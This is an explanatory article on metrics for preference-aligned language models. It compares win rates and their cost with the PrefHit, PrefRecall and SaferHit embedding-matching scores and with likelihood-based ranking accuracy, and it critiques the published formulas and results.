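# Hit-rate and recall metrics for preference alignment as substitutes for win rates

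## Preference data, win rates and their cost

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers push a language model towards answers people prefer. To check whether this worked, researchers usually have a person or another language model compare two models' answers to the same prompts. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which its answer is preferred. Every new pair of answers needs a new judgement, so some researchers instead use automatic scores that compare a model with a list of answers people have already ranked. Two such scores, hit rate and recall, are borrowed from information retrieval. Hit rate is the share of prompts for which the answer a model selects is among the best in the list. Recall is the share of the best answers that the model selects, averaged over prompts.

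### Preference data and the models trained on it

The smallest unit of preference data is a pair. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write it as $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. A pair records which answer is better, but not by how much or whether either is good.

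When a prompt has more than two answers, people can rank all M of them. The fixed set of M answers is the candidate pool, and their order is the reference ranking. A ranking of M answers contains M(M−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of five contains ten. Question-and-answer sites produce such rankings as a by-product. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly ten million programming entries from Stack Exchange, where the asker can pick an answer and other readers vote.

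Preference labels contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 pairs from a public dataset, estimated how much each pair helped on validation data, and then trained the models further on only the least helpful third. The models got worse at telling chosen from rejected answers on held-out pairs, which the researchers attributed to noisy or ambiguous labels. The same noise affects any score calculated on the assumption that a reference ranking is correct.

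The model under evaluation is called the policy. It is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone with access to those probabilities can therefore compute how likely the policy is to write any given text, even one it would almost never write.

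A reward model gives an answer a single quality score $r(x, y)$. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, describe the usual construction: a language model reads the prompt and the answer, and one extra layer turns its internal state at the last token into a number. Developers train it on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, which ties the gap between two scores to the probability that people prefer the first answer:

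$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In one example, a reward model gives 1.23 to a short, correct account of what mitochondria do and −0.92 to a long, wrong one. The gap of 2.15 corresponds to a preference probability of about 90% for the short account. The two scores alone don't show whether the gap comes from the error or the length.

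Developers commonly use reward models to rank several answers and keep the best, or to provide the training signal for a policy. The second use is classic reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the reward model first and then trains the policy against it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It raises the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both likelihoods against a frozen reference copy of the model. The DPO paper also gives a version for whole rankings, using the Plackett–Luce model, which generalizes Bradley–Terry from pairs to ordered lists. Yang and colleagues point out that the paper reports no experimental results for this version. Later methods that train on ranked lists include PRO, LiPO, and Yang and colleagues' own method, SeAdpra.

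### The win rate

Take N prompts and two models, A and B. On prompt $i$ let $s_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers A's answer, 0 if the judge prefers B's, and ½ if the judge declares a tie. The win rate of A against B is

$$W(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

With this rule $W(A,B)$ and $W(B,A)$ always add up to 1, and two equally good models both score 0.5.

Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, regardless of its content (order bias). The standard remedy doubles the number of judgements by judging each pair twice, once with A's answer first and once with B's, and setting $s_i$ to the mean of the two verdicts. If the judge picks the first answer both times, $s_i$ is ½, the same as for a tie.

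*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) counts only strict wins, so a tie adds nothing to either model's win rate instead of half a win to each. GPT-4o judged the answers of six Llama models to 500 chat questions, and the best model had an average win rate of 0.386. The mean of the six averages was 0.316, whereas it would be exactly 0.5 if ties counted as half. This implies that the judge declared a tie in about 37% of the comparisons.

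This can change who wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct a case with two prompts, each of which has one good and one bad answer. Three models give the good answer with these probabilities:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

When each model samples its answers independently, the average strict win rates are 0.155, 0.157 and 0.162 for models 1, 2 and 3, so model 3 comes first and model 1 last. When all three share the same random numbers, model 1 comes first with 0.053, ahead of model 3 (0.030) and model 2 (0.023). The paper presents this reversal as a reason to control the randomness in sampling, but it also depends a good deal on how ties are counted. If a tie counts as half a win, the averages are 0.504, 0.496 and 0.500 under both ways of sampling, and model 1 comes first. A win rate reported without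 its tie rule therefore omits information that can change the order of the models.

Judges, especially model judges, tend to prefer the longer of two answers, so a developer can raise a model's win rate by training it to pad its answers. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 prompts, has reported a length-controlled win rate since 2024 to correct for this length bias.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. A policy that wins 70% of the time against a weak model may be worse than one that wins 45% of the time against a strong model. Win rates between pairs of models also may not give a consistent ranking. If the judge ranks three models A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three prompts.

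### How many judgements a comparison needs

A full comparison of m models on N prompts pairs every model with every other, and takes

$$N \cdot \frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

judgements, or twice that in both orders. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, use the doubled count as the normal one for model judges. Eight models on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts form 28 pairs, which makes 22,540 judgements, or 45,080 in both orders. A ninth model has to meet all eight of the others, which adds 6,440 (12,880 in both orders).

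Yang and colleagues argue for a score that needs fewer comparisons than win rates do. If a researcher has compared model A with B, C and D and then improves A, all of A's old win rates are out of date, and the new A must be compared with all three again. If somebody publishes a new model E, A must be compared with E as well. In the example with eight models, one upgrade requires 7 × 805 = 5,635 new judgements, or 11,270 in both orders. A score computed against a ranked list needs only one evaluation of the new model, however many other models there are. Yang and colleagues propose two such scores, PrefHit and PrefRecall, which match a generated answer to the ranked candidates.

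The count is correct if every model is compared with every other. However, popular automatic benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which both use a model as the judge, compare each model with one fixed opponent. On AlpacaEval, a new or upgraded model therefore needs 805 judgements (1,610 if each pair of answers is judged in both orders), however many models are already on the list. According to Gao and colleagues, benchmarks of this type reach a rank correlation of around 0.95 with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers to their own prompts.

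Comparing every model with the same opponent saves comparisons, but it makes every result depend on which opponent is chosen. Two models may both beat the opponent on the same 60 prompts out of 100 and lose on the same 40. Their win rates are then identical, yet one of them could beat the other on all 100 prompts in a direct comparison. The problem is worse when the opponent is far too weak or far too strong, because every model's win rate is then close to 1 or 0.

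Yang and colleagues also undercut their argument about re-evaluation, apparently unintentionally, in how they describe the win rate. They describe it as giving every answer an absolute quality score and then counting whose score is higher. If evaluators worked that way, they could score a new model's 805 answers once and compare those scores with the ones already on file, without re-evaluating any earlier model. Eight models would need 6,440 scorings in all, and a ninth would add 805. The argument holds only when the judge looks at two answers side by side.

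Gao and colleagues found that, with the same number of calls to the judge, scoring answers one at a time worked slightly better than comparing them side by side when the judge was a strong model, but considerably worse when it was a weaker one.

### What a judgement costs in late 2026

Providers charge by the token, so the price of a judge call depends on its length. The table assumes 1,500 tokens of input (instructions, the prompt and two answers of medium length) and 200 tokens of output, enough for a verdict with a short reason. It uses the list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Pricing* in late 2026. It includes GPT-4 Turbo because that model was among the best judges in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. The last row estimates the cost of a person who needs three minutes per comparison and earns $20 an hour, with each pair of answers shown once, in random order.

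| Judge | One judgement | Eight models, all pairs | A ninth model, against all eight | A ninth model, against one fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.00025 | $11 | $3 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.00054 | $24 | $7 | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.01 | $451 | $129 | $16 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $0.021 | $947 | $270 | $34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.025 | $1,127 | $322 | $40 |
| Person (one order) | $1 | $22,540 | $6,440 | $805 |

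Both companies charge half price for work sent through their batch services, which take longer to return results, and an evaluation can nearly always wait. Prices have also changed quickly. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less* (2026), lists that summer's price cuts, including an 80% cut for Luna. With Luna as the judge, the full comparison of eight models would have cost $122 before the cut and now costs $24.

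The original cost argument therefore has little force for model judges, since eleven dollars, or even a thousand, is small beside the cost of training eight models. Cost still matters at larger scales. A judge that reasons at length before its verdict might produce 2,000 tokens instead of 200, which would raise the cost of the full comparison with Opus 5.5 as the judge from $451 to about $2,070. Comparing 200 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model) pair by pair takes 32 million calls, which cost $8,000 with Haiku and $320,000 with Opus. That expense comes mostly from comparing every pair, because comparing the same 200 checkpoints against a fixed opponent takes 322,000 calls, which cost about $80 with Haiku and $3,200 with Opus.

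Prices don't show whether the cheapest models judge well enough. Gao and colleagues report a somewhat encouraging result for Llama-3.1-70B, a model with open weights. With suitable prompts and side-by-side comparison, its rankings of systems agreed closely with Chatbot Arena's (a correlation of 0.93). However, they also found that agreement with people fell sharply when the systems were of similar quality, as successive checkpoints of one model are. Calling the same judge more times doesn't remove its bias.

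The argument is much stronger for human judges. Three minutes and $20 an hour are assumptions, and probably low ones for programming questions, but the hours alone are too many to spend on every checkpoint. The full comparison would take about 1,130 hours of reading, and comparing a single new model with a fixed opponent would take about 40. Using several annotators per comparison, a sensible precaution when people disagree, multiplies those hours. Chatbot Arena gets its votes from volunteers and had collected more than 1.5 million of them for over 100 systems when Gao and colleagues wrote. Spread evenly, that would still be only about 300 votes for each pair of systems, on prompts the users chose.

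### Two families of substitute

The cheaper scores need no new judgements because they reuse the preferences in a reference ranking. They fall into two families, depending on whether the policy generates any text.

In one family of these metrics, which includes PrefHit and PrefRecall, the policy generates an answer to the prompt and a program measures how similar that answer is to each candidate in the pool. The score depends on where the most similar candidates stand in the reference ranking. The program usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. At OpenAI's lowest price of $0.02 per million tokens, embedding 805 answers of 500 tokens each costs less than one cent. Win rates also require the policy to generate answers, so these metrics save only the judge's fee. But similarity to a good candidate doesn't guarantee quality. An answer may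 resemble the best candidate in topic and wording but get the one important fact wrong, and an answer better than everything in the pool has no equally good candidate to match.

The other family of metrics checks whether the likelihoods the policy assigns to the fixed candidates put them in the same order as people's preferences, without generating any text. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher likelihood. For a whole pool of candidates, top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the candidate with the highest likelihood is also the best in the reference ranking. Both metrics need only one pass through the model per candidate, with no sampling or embedding, and give the same result on every run. However, they require the candidates' token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. They also test the policy on other people's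 answers, some of which it might almost never generate itself.

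## Matching a generated answer to ranked references: PrefHit and PrefRecall

### The study behind the two metrics

Yang and colleagues wanted to train and evaluate models that answer programming questions, where one question often has several good answers. In their example, someone asks how to prepare a dataset with both numerical and categorical features in Python. One answer has the most likes and views, the asker accepted another, and a third uses the latest version of the software. Training on pairs of answers would discard most of this information, so their method, SeAdpra, trains the policy on a ranking of all the answers to a question.

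SeAdpra builds the training order without human labelling. It uses two properties of each answer: how closely the text matches the question, and how many votes it has, with a discount for age. For each property, the distance between answers $i$ and $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij} = \big(G(i)-G(j)\big)\left(\frac{1}{\log(l_i+1)}-\frac{1}{\log(l_j+1)}\right),$$

where $G$ grows with the property and $l$ is the answer's position in the ranking. Multiplying the distances for the two properties gives a single number for each pair, and the method builds the order by repeatedly picking out the pair with the largest one. The policy then learns to imitate the top answer, and also to give it a higher likelihood than the rest. The comparison is repeated with each answer in turn as the preferred one, and the penalties on the others are lighter the higher they rank.

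The researchers trained Llama2-7B with SeAdpra and with six other methods, and tested the resulting models on 276 programming questions from Stack Exchange. They also tested eight general models without further training, and compared SeAdpra with PRO on eight more Stack Exchange topics, such as cooking and politics. SeAdpra had the highest PrefHit on the programming questions, 0.366, or 101 of the 276. RRHF, another method that trains on several answers per question, came second among the trained models with 91, and the original Llama2-7B got 56.

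### From a generated answer to a score

PrefHit and PrefRecall share a procedure:

1. Give the policy the question and let it write one answer.
2. Run this answer and each of the M candidates through an encoder, which turns a text into an embedding.
3. Compute the similarity between the answer and every candidate, and sort the candidates from most to least similar.
4. Look up where the most similar candidates stand in the reference ranking.

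The policy has no access to the candidates when it writes, and the encoder has no access to the reference ranking.

Let N be the number of prompts. For prompt $i$, let $\hat y_i$ be the answer the policy wrote, $R^i_1,\dots,R^i_M$ the candidates, and $G_i(k)$ the set of the $k$ best candidates in the reference ranking. Let $\Phi_i$ be the candidate most similar to $\hat y_i$, and $\Psi_i(k)$ the set of the $k$ most similar. The indicator $\mathbb{I}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

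$$\text{PrefHit@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(\Phi_i \in G_i(k)\big), \qquad \Phi_i=\arg\max_j\ \mathrm{Sim}(\hat y_i, R^i_j),$$

$$\text{PrefRecall@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\Psi_i(k)\cap G_i(k)|}{k}.$$

Suppose a pool has five candidates and the reference order is R3, R1, R5, R2, R4. The policy writes an answer whose similarities are 0.82 to R1, 0.79 to R3, 0.70 to R4, 0.61 to R2 and 0.55 to R5. The nearest candidate is R1, which is second in the reference order. The last column of the table shows the overlap divided by 2 for every $k$, as in the formula that Yang and colleagues published in February 2025.

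| k | k nearest | k best | Hit@k | Recall@k | Overlap divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | R3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | R1, R3 | R3, R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | R1, R3, R4 | R3, R1, R5 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | R1, R3, R4, R2 | R3, R1, R5, R2 | 1 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | all | all | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The 2 is almost certainly a misprint for $k$, since the published formula allows a recall above 1 and the published scores don't fit it. The paper gives RRHF a PrefRecall of 0.8234. With 276 questions, that is 909 matches out of a possible 1,104 (4 × 276), so the researchers must have used $k=4$ and divided by 4. Dividing by 2 would have given 1.65. The paper also uses $k$ for both the size of the pool and the cut-off, which matters when implementing the formula because every score would be 1 if the two were equal.

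A more serious problem, found by the same arithmetic, is that the main results table appears to list recall@3 for some models and recall@4 for others in one column, labeled only "PrefRecall". The paper gives 0.6171 for Slic, a method that trains on pairs of answers. No whole number of matches out of 1,104 (4 × 276) produces that figure, but 511 out of 828 (3 × 276) does. Among the untrained models, Qwen2-7B's 0.8179 fits only $k=4$ and Llama3-8B's 0.6425 fits only $k=3$, so the large gap between them may come from $k$ rather than the models. A few entries fit neither value. Recall in a small pool rises steeply with $k$ even if the candidates are picked at random, so a PrefRecall figure is nearly meaningless unless $k$ is given.

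### What hit and recall count

PrefHit depends only on which candidate is nearest to the generated answer, regardless of how similar the two are or how narrow the lead is. In the example, R1's similarity is 0.03 higher than R3's, so a slightly different wording could have changed hit@1 from 0 to 1. If the policy had refused to answer, or had answered some other question, all five similarities might have been around 0.1, but the policy would still have scored a hit if R3 happened to be nearest. Counting answers below a minimum similarity as misses would remove the worst of these cases, though the threshold would need its own justification.

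For $k$ above 1, PrefHit also ignores the nearest candidate's rank within the top $k$. Raising $k$ can never turn a hit into a miss, so a researcher can make PrefHit as high as they like by choosing a large $k$. This is less of a problem if the paper also reports hit@1.

PrefRecall uses more of the ranking than PrefHit, but a high value is harder to interpret. The score is highest when the generated answer resembles all of the $k$ best candidates more than any of the others. But good answers needn't resemble each other, as when two excellent solutions to a programming problem use different libraries.

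If the policy reproduces R3, the best candidate, word for word, its hit@1 is 1, but its recall@2 depends on which other candidate is most similar to R3. Recall@2 is 1 if that candidate is R1 and ½ if it is R4, the worst candidate. The policy's answer is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the pool. An evaluator can measure how much this matters by scoring the best candidate of every pool as though a model had written it. If these candidates have an average recall@2 of 0.7, a model at 0.65 has little left to gain on this metric by writing more like the best answers.

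Recall also has a minimum above zero in small pools. Among five candidates, the four nearest and the four best must have at least three in common, so recall@4 is either 0.75 or 1. It is 1 when the least similar candidate is also the worst, so recall@4 measures only distance from the worst answer, not closeness to good ones.

Hit and recall can also move in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues removed parts of SeAdpra one at a time to see what each contributed. The full method scored 34.8% on PrefHit and 82.5% on PrefRecall. A variant that compared answers only by how well their text matched the question had the best PrefRecall, 83.5%, but its PrefHit was 30.9% and its BLEU score, which measures overlap in short word sequences with a reference text, fell from 17.4 to 9.9. The researchers explain this by saying that a less accurate answer "recalls more possibilities". That may be right,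 since a vague answer could be moderately close to several good candidates at once. But PrefRecall ranged only from 82.2% to 83.5% across all seven variants. That is about 14 matches out of 1,104 if $k$ was 4 here as well, and I wouldn't base an explanation on so small a difference.

### Choosing the similarity measure

These metrics depend on step 3, because the encoder determines which candidate the policy gets credit for. According to Yang and colleagues, human annotators have traditionally made this match, which is slow and expensive. They replaced the annotators with LLM2Vec, a method that turns a text-generating language model into an encoder, because its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with human labels on the 276-item test set.

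The paper defines the metrics using 0.98 as the agreement between LLM2Vec's scores and human labels, but its list of the metrics' advantages gives 0.98 as the agreement between the metrics themselves and human annotations. The first description is more specific and fits the argument for replacing the annotators. If the first description is right, the figure supports using LLM2Vec to measure similarity. It doesn't show that people prefer answers similar to highly ranked candidates, and a substitute for win rates needs evidence that they do.

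Even as evidence about similarity, a correlation of 0.98 doesn't show that the encoder reliably picks the nearest candidate. PrefHit depends on which of a few candidates is nearest to the generated answer, and their similarities are often close because they all answer the same question. Suppose the similarities across the whole test set have a standard deviation of 0.15. A correlation of 0.98 then leaves a typical error of about 0.03. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, a lead of 0.03, like R1's over R3 in the example, favors the wrong candidate about a quarter of the time. The share of pools in which the encoder and a person pick the same nearest candidate would be more useful than the correlation.

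*Multi-perspective Preference Alignment of LLMs for Programming-Community Question Answering* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, gives an example in which similarity and quality diverge. A user asks how to request a web address in Python. The answer with the most votes, 745, uses the urllib.request module. The user accepted an answer with 586 votes that uses an older form of urllib, which is out of date in Python 3. A language model recommends a different library, requests, and adds a step-by-step guide. One candidate in the pool also uses requests, but it has only 12 votes.

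An encoder would probably match the model's answer to the one with 12 votes, so PrefHit@1 would be 0 even though the model's answer works. If the reference ranking put the accepted answer first, a policy that copied that answer's outdated code would score 1.

There are many alternatives to LLM2Vec, and they don't all rank models the same way. The same paper scores models with BLEU and with BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual tokens instead of exact words. Code Llama 7B scored higher than CodeT5+, another programming model, on BLEU (11.86 to 3.86), but CodeT5+ scored higher on BERTScore (75.96 to 70.10). These scores are average similarities to a reference text, not choices among ranked candidates, but a PrefHit built on one measure could easily rank two models differently from a PrefHit built on the other. Recomputing the metric with a second, unrelated encoder takes very little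 computation and shows whether the models stay in the same order.

A second encoder would be especially useful for SeAdpra, because the method also uses LLM2Vec in training, to measure how well each candidate matches the question. Training may therefore move the policy towards text that LLM2Vec scores as similar, and the metric would count this as better alignment with people's preferences. The other six methods don't have this possible advantage.

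Some preferences may not show up in an embedding space at all. *Similarity-Constrained Reweighting for Complex Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives an example from another field. Its method answers queries over a database of linked facts and uses similarity between embeddings to adjust the results to a user's likes and dislikes. To test whether the embeddings suit a given preference, the researchers group the liked and disliked items by similarity and find the smallest group that contains every liked item. If that group also contains many disliked items, similarity can't separate the two. The researchers found that their method captured a preference less well when the embedding space fitted it poorly.

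Before scoring any model, an evaluator can run a similar test on a candidate pool by checking whether the preferred candidates' embeddings are closer to each other than to the rest. They may not be for programming answers, because a correct function and one with a reversed comparison sign may have almost the same embedding.

Length can also affect the match. A long candidate includes more material, so it may resemble a long generated answer regardless of the details in either. Limiting output length changes the text the encoder receives, and the safety results below show that such a limit can change PrefHit as much as the training method does.

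Embedding spaces with many dimensions also tend to contain hubs, points that are the nearest neighbour of an unusually large number of others. If one candidate in a pool is a hub, most models' answers will match it whatever they contain. Those models then get the same score on that prompt, a hit if the hub ranks high and a miss if it ranks low. To find hubs, an evaluator can match each pool against answers to unrelated questions and look for candidates that are still the nearest most of the time.

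### SaferHit: the two-candidate version

Yang and colleagues applied the same procedure to safety, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with two answers to each prompt and separate labels for which is more helpful and which is safer. SaferHit is the share of prompts on which the generated answer is closer to the safer answer than to the other one. PrefHit on the same data is the share on which it is closer to the more helpful answer.

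With two candidates, $k=1$ is the only useful setting, because at $k=2$ both candidates count as best and every score is 1. At $k=1$, the overlap is 1 if the nearest candidate is the safer one and 0 otherwise. Hit and recall are therefore equal, as they are at $k=1$ in larger pools, and the paper reports only SaferHit. This is another sign that the 2 in the published recall formula is a mistake, since dividing by 2 would make SaferRecall half of SaferHit.

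"Safer" is a relative label, so a model can get a SaferHit of 0 without writing anything unsafe. In one entry, the prompt is about getting a free subscription to watch basketball playoffs. One answer explains that there isn't one and lists channels that show the games, while the other recommends a free trial of a streaming service. The labels mark both answers as safe, the first as more helpful and the second as safer. A model that writes something close to the first gets a PrefHit of 1 and a SaferHit of 0.

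The researchers tested three versions of Llama2-7B at output lengths of 32 and 64. SFT only trains the model to imitate good answers. The toxicity score comes from Perspective API, an automatic classifier of abusive language, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Output length | PrefHit | SaferHit | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32 | 0.525 | 0.522 | 0.025 |
| PRO | 32 | 0.537 | 0.540 | 0.006 |
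| SeAdpra | 32 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.005 |
| SFT | 64 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.192 |
| PRO | 64 | 0.556 | 0.542 | 0.006 |
| SeAdpra | 64 | 0.566 | 0.551 | 0.006 |

Doubling the output length raised PrefHit by about 0.02 for all three models, as much as the difference between SFT and SeAdpra at either length. The longer answers may have been better, or they may only have given the encoder more text to match, and the scores don't show which. Either way, comparing PrefHit between papers with different output limits would be a mistake.

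The SaferHit results are more worrying. At length 64, SFT's toxicity was 32 times PRO's, yet SFT had a slightly higher SaferHit. This is probably because the researchers chose prompts from the harmless part of the dataset. SaferHit still matches an abusive answer to its nearest neighbour, but both possible neighbours are harmless, so it can't detect the abuse. Toxicity is a narrow measure of safety, but a safety metric should reflect a difference that large.

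### Hit rate and recall in search and recommendation

Search engines and recommender systems rank items themselves. A search engine scores every document for a query and lists the highest first, so evaluators can compare its output directly with the documents people have marked as relevant. A language model writes a new text instead of choosing one from the pool, so PrefHit and PrefRecall add an encoder to match that text to the references. The score therefore depends on both the policy and the encoder, and evaluators cannot tell from the score which of them made a mistake.

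The formulas also changed when they were adapted from recommendation. In recommendation, an evaluator typically hides one item that each user went on to choose, and hit rate at $k$ is the share of users for whom the hidden item appears among the system's top $k$ suggestions. PrefHit@k instead checks whether the candidate most similar to the policy's answer is among the $k$ best-ranked candidates. The two versions are equal at $k=1$ but can differ at larger $k$. If a generated answer is most similar to the worst candidate and second most similar to the best, the recommender's version of hit@2 is 1, while PrefHit@2 is 0.

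Recall in search is the share of all relevant documents that appear among the top $k$ results:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{|\text{top } k \text{ results} \cap \text{relevant documents}|}{|\text{relevant documents}|}.$$

In document retrieval, the set of relevant documents doesn't depend on $k$, so a longer list of results cannot lower recall. PrefRecall treats the $k$ best candidates as the relevant ones, so the relevant and selected sets both grow with $k$. This is why recall could fall from 1 to 2/3 in the example when $k$ went from 2 to 3. Because both sets have $k$ members, recall always equals precision, the share of selected items that are relevant, and there is no trade-off between them to report.

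The pool is also much smaller than in search. A search engine picks ten documents out of millions, so a random choice would almost never include a relevant one. With a pool of five, matches by chance are common, so a hit rate that would be high for a search engine may be unremarkable here.

A language model can also rank candidate answers directly if the evaluator supplies them. One task in *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the preferences of particular communities, gives the model a description of a community, a question and several candidate answers. The model predicts how the community's preferences divide among the answers. Top-1 accuracy is the fraction of questions on which the answer with the highest predicted share is the community's actual favourite. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, compares the whole predicted order with the real one.

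This removes the encoder and its errors, but it tests a different ability. Predicting which answer a community will like is closer to judging than to writing, and a model may do it well without writing such answers itself.

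## Scoring fixed candidates by likelihood: ranking accuracy and top-1 accuracy

To score fixed candidates, an evaluator feeds in the prompt followed by each candidate in turn, reads off the probability the policy gives to each token, and combines these into one score per candidate. Sorting the scores gives the policy's order. The usual starting point is the log-likelihood, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities:

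$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the candidate and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. Only the candidate's tokens count, not the prompt's. The last of them should be the marker that ends an answer, because without it the sum gives the probability of any text that begins with $y$.

### Comparing the policy's order with the reference ranking

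Let $s(x,y)$ be the score, however the evaluator computes it. For N preference pairs, ranking accuracy is

$$\text{Ranking accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(s(x_i,y_{w,i}) > s(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

For a pool of M candidates, let $r_j$ be candidate $j$'s position in the reference ranking (1 is best) and $\hat r_j$ its position in the policy's order. Let C be the number of pairs that both orders arrange the same way, and D the number they arrange in opposite ways. If there are no ties, the common metrics for one prompt are

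$$\text{Top-1} = \mathbb{I}\big(\arg\max_j s_j = \arg\min_j r_j\big), \qquad \text{Pairwise accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+D},$$

$$\text{Kendall's } \tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}, \qquad \text{Spearman's } \rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j (r_j-\hat r_j)^2}{M(M^2-1)},$$

$$\text{Exact match} = \mathbb{I}\big(\hat r_j = r_j \text{ for every } j\big).$$

The evaluator then averages each of them over the prompts.

Suppose the pool's reference order is again R3, R1, R5, R2, R4, and the policy's order is R1, R3, R5, R2, R4. The two orders differ on one of the ten pairs, R3 and R1, so C is 9 and D is 1. R3 and R1 are each one place off, so the squared rank differences add up to 2.

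| Metric | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | R1 is not R3 | 0 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 9/10 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's τ | (9 − 1)/10 | 0.8 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 − 12/120 | 0.9 |
| Exact match | one pair out of order | 0 |

If the policy had swapped R2 and R4 at the bottom instead, top-1 would be 1 and every other value would stay the same. The two correlations and pairwise accuracy treat a mistake about the best answers like a mistake about the worst. Kendall's τ is pairwise accuracy rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so reporting both adds no information. Spearman's ρ squares each candidate's distance from its correct rank, so it falls further when one candidate is far out of place. Moving R3 to the bottom and keeping the rest in order gets four pairs wrong, for a τ of 0.2 and a ρ of 0. The order R5, R1, R3, R4, R2 also gets four pairs wrong and has the same τ, but its ρ is 0.5.

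These differences can change which method looks best. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) reports all five metrics. In one comparison of four training methods, the method with the highest top-1 accuracy had the lowest Spearman correlation.

When a pool has more than two candidates, "ranking accuracy" can refer to different metrics. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses it for exact match. *HEAL* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for (τ + 1)/2, which equals pairwise accuracy when there are no ties. The order in the table scores 0 by the first definition and 0.9 by the second.

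Ties in the human labels also need a scoring rule. Chen and colleagues count a tied pair as correct if the policy's two likelihoods differ by less than 0.01. Taken literally, this rule makes every tied pair correct, because the probability of a whole answer is far below 0.01. But including ties lowered one model's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.4%, so the code almost certainly compared something else. Excluding tied pairs is simpler and easier to reproduce.

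### Sum, average or log-ratio

The sum of a candidate's token log-probabilities measures exactly how likely the policy is to generate it. However, log-probabilities are never positive, so each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged, and short candidates tend to rank highest regardless of content. Dividing the sum by $L$ gives the length-normalised log-likelihood, which is the average log-probability per token.

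DPO suggests another score. Its objective treats the policy as though it contained a reward model, with the implicit reward

$$r_\theta = \beta\,(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the answer's log-likelihood under $\pi_\theta$, the policy in training, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is its log-likelihood under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference copy. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective keeps the policy close to the copy. The implicit reward measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's likelihood. Since $\beta$ is the same for every answer, the log-ratio (the difference in brackets) ranks answers in the same order as the implicit reward.

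The next table gives invented but plausible numbers for the five candidates, in reference order. The better answers are longer, as they often are in preference data.

| Candidate | Tokens | Sum, policy | Average, policy | Sum, reference copy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | 200 | −180 | −0.90 | −190 | +10 |
| R1 | 120 | −96 | −0.80 | −100 | +4 |
| R5 | 150 | −150 | −1.00 | −157 | +7 |
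| R2 | 60 | −66 | −1.10 | −63 | −3 |
| R4 | 40 | −52 | −1.30 | −51 | −1 |

One policy and one pool then produce three different orders:

| Score | Order | Top-1 | Pairwise | τ | ρ | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | R4, R2, R1, R5, R3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Average | R1, R3, R5, R2, R4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Log-ratio | R3, R5, R1, R4, R2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

The sum ranks the worst answer above the best one, because 40 fairly unlikely tokens lower it less than 200 likely ones do. The average ranks R3 above R4 but still below R1. The log-ratio ranks R3 above both, because training raised its likelihood the most.

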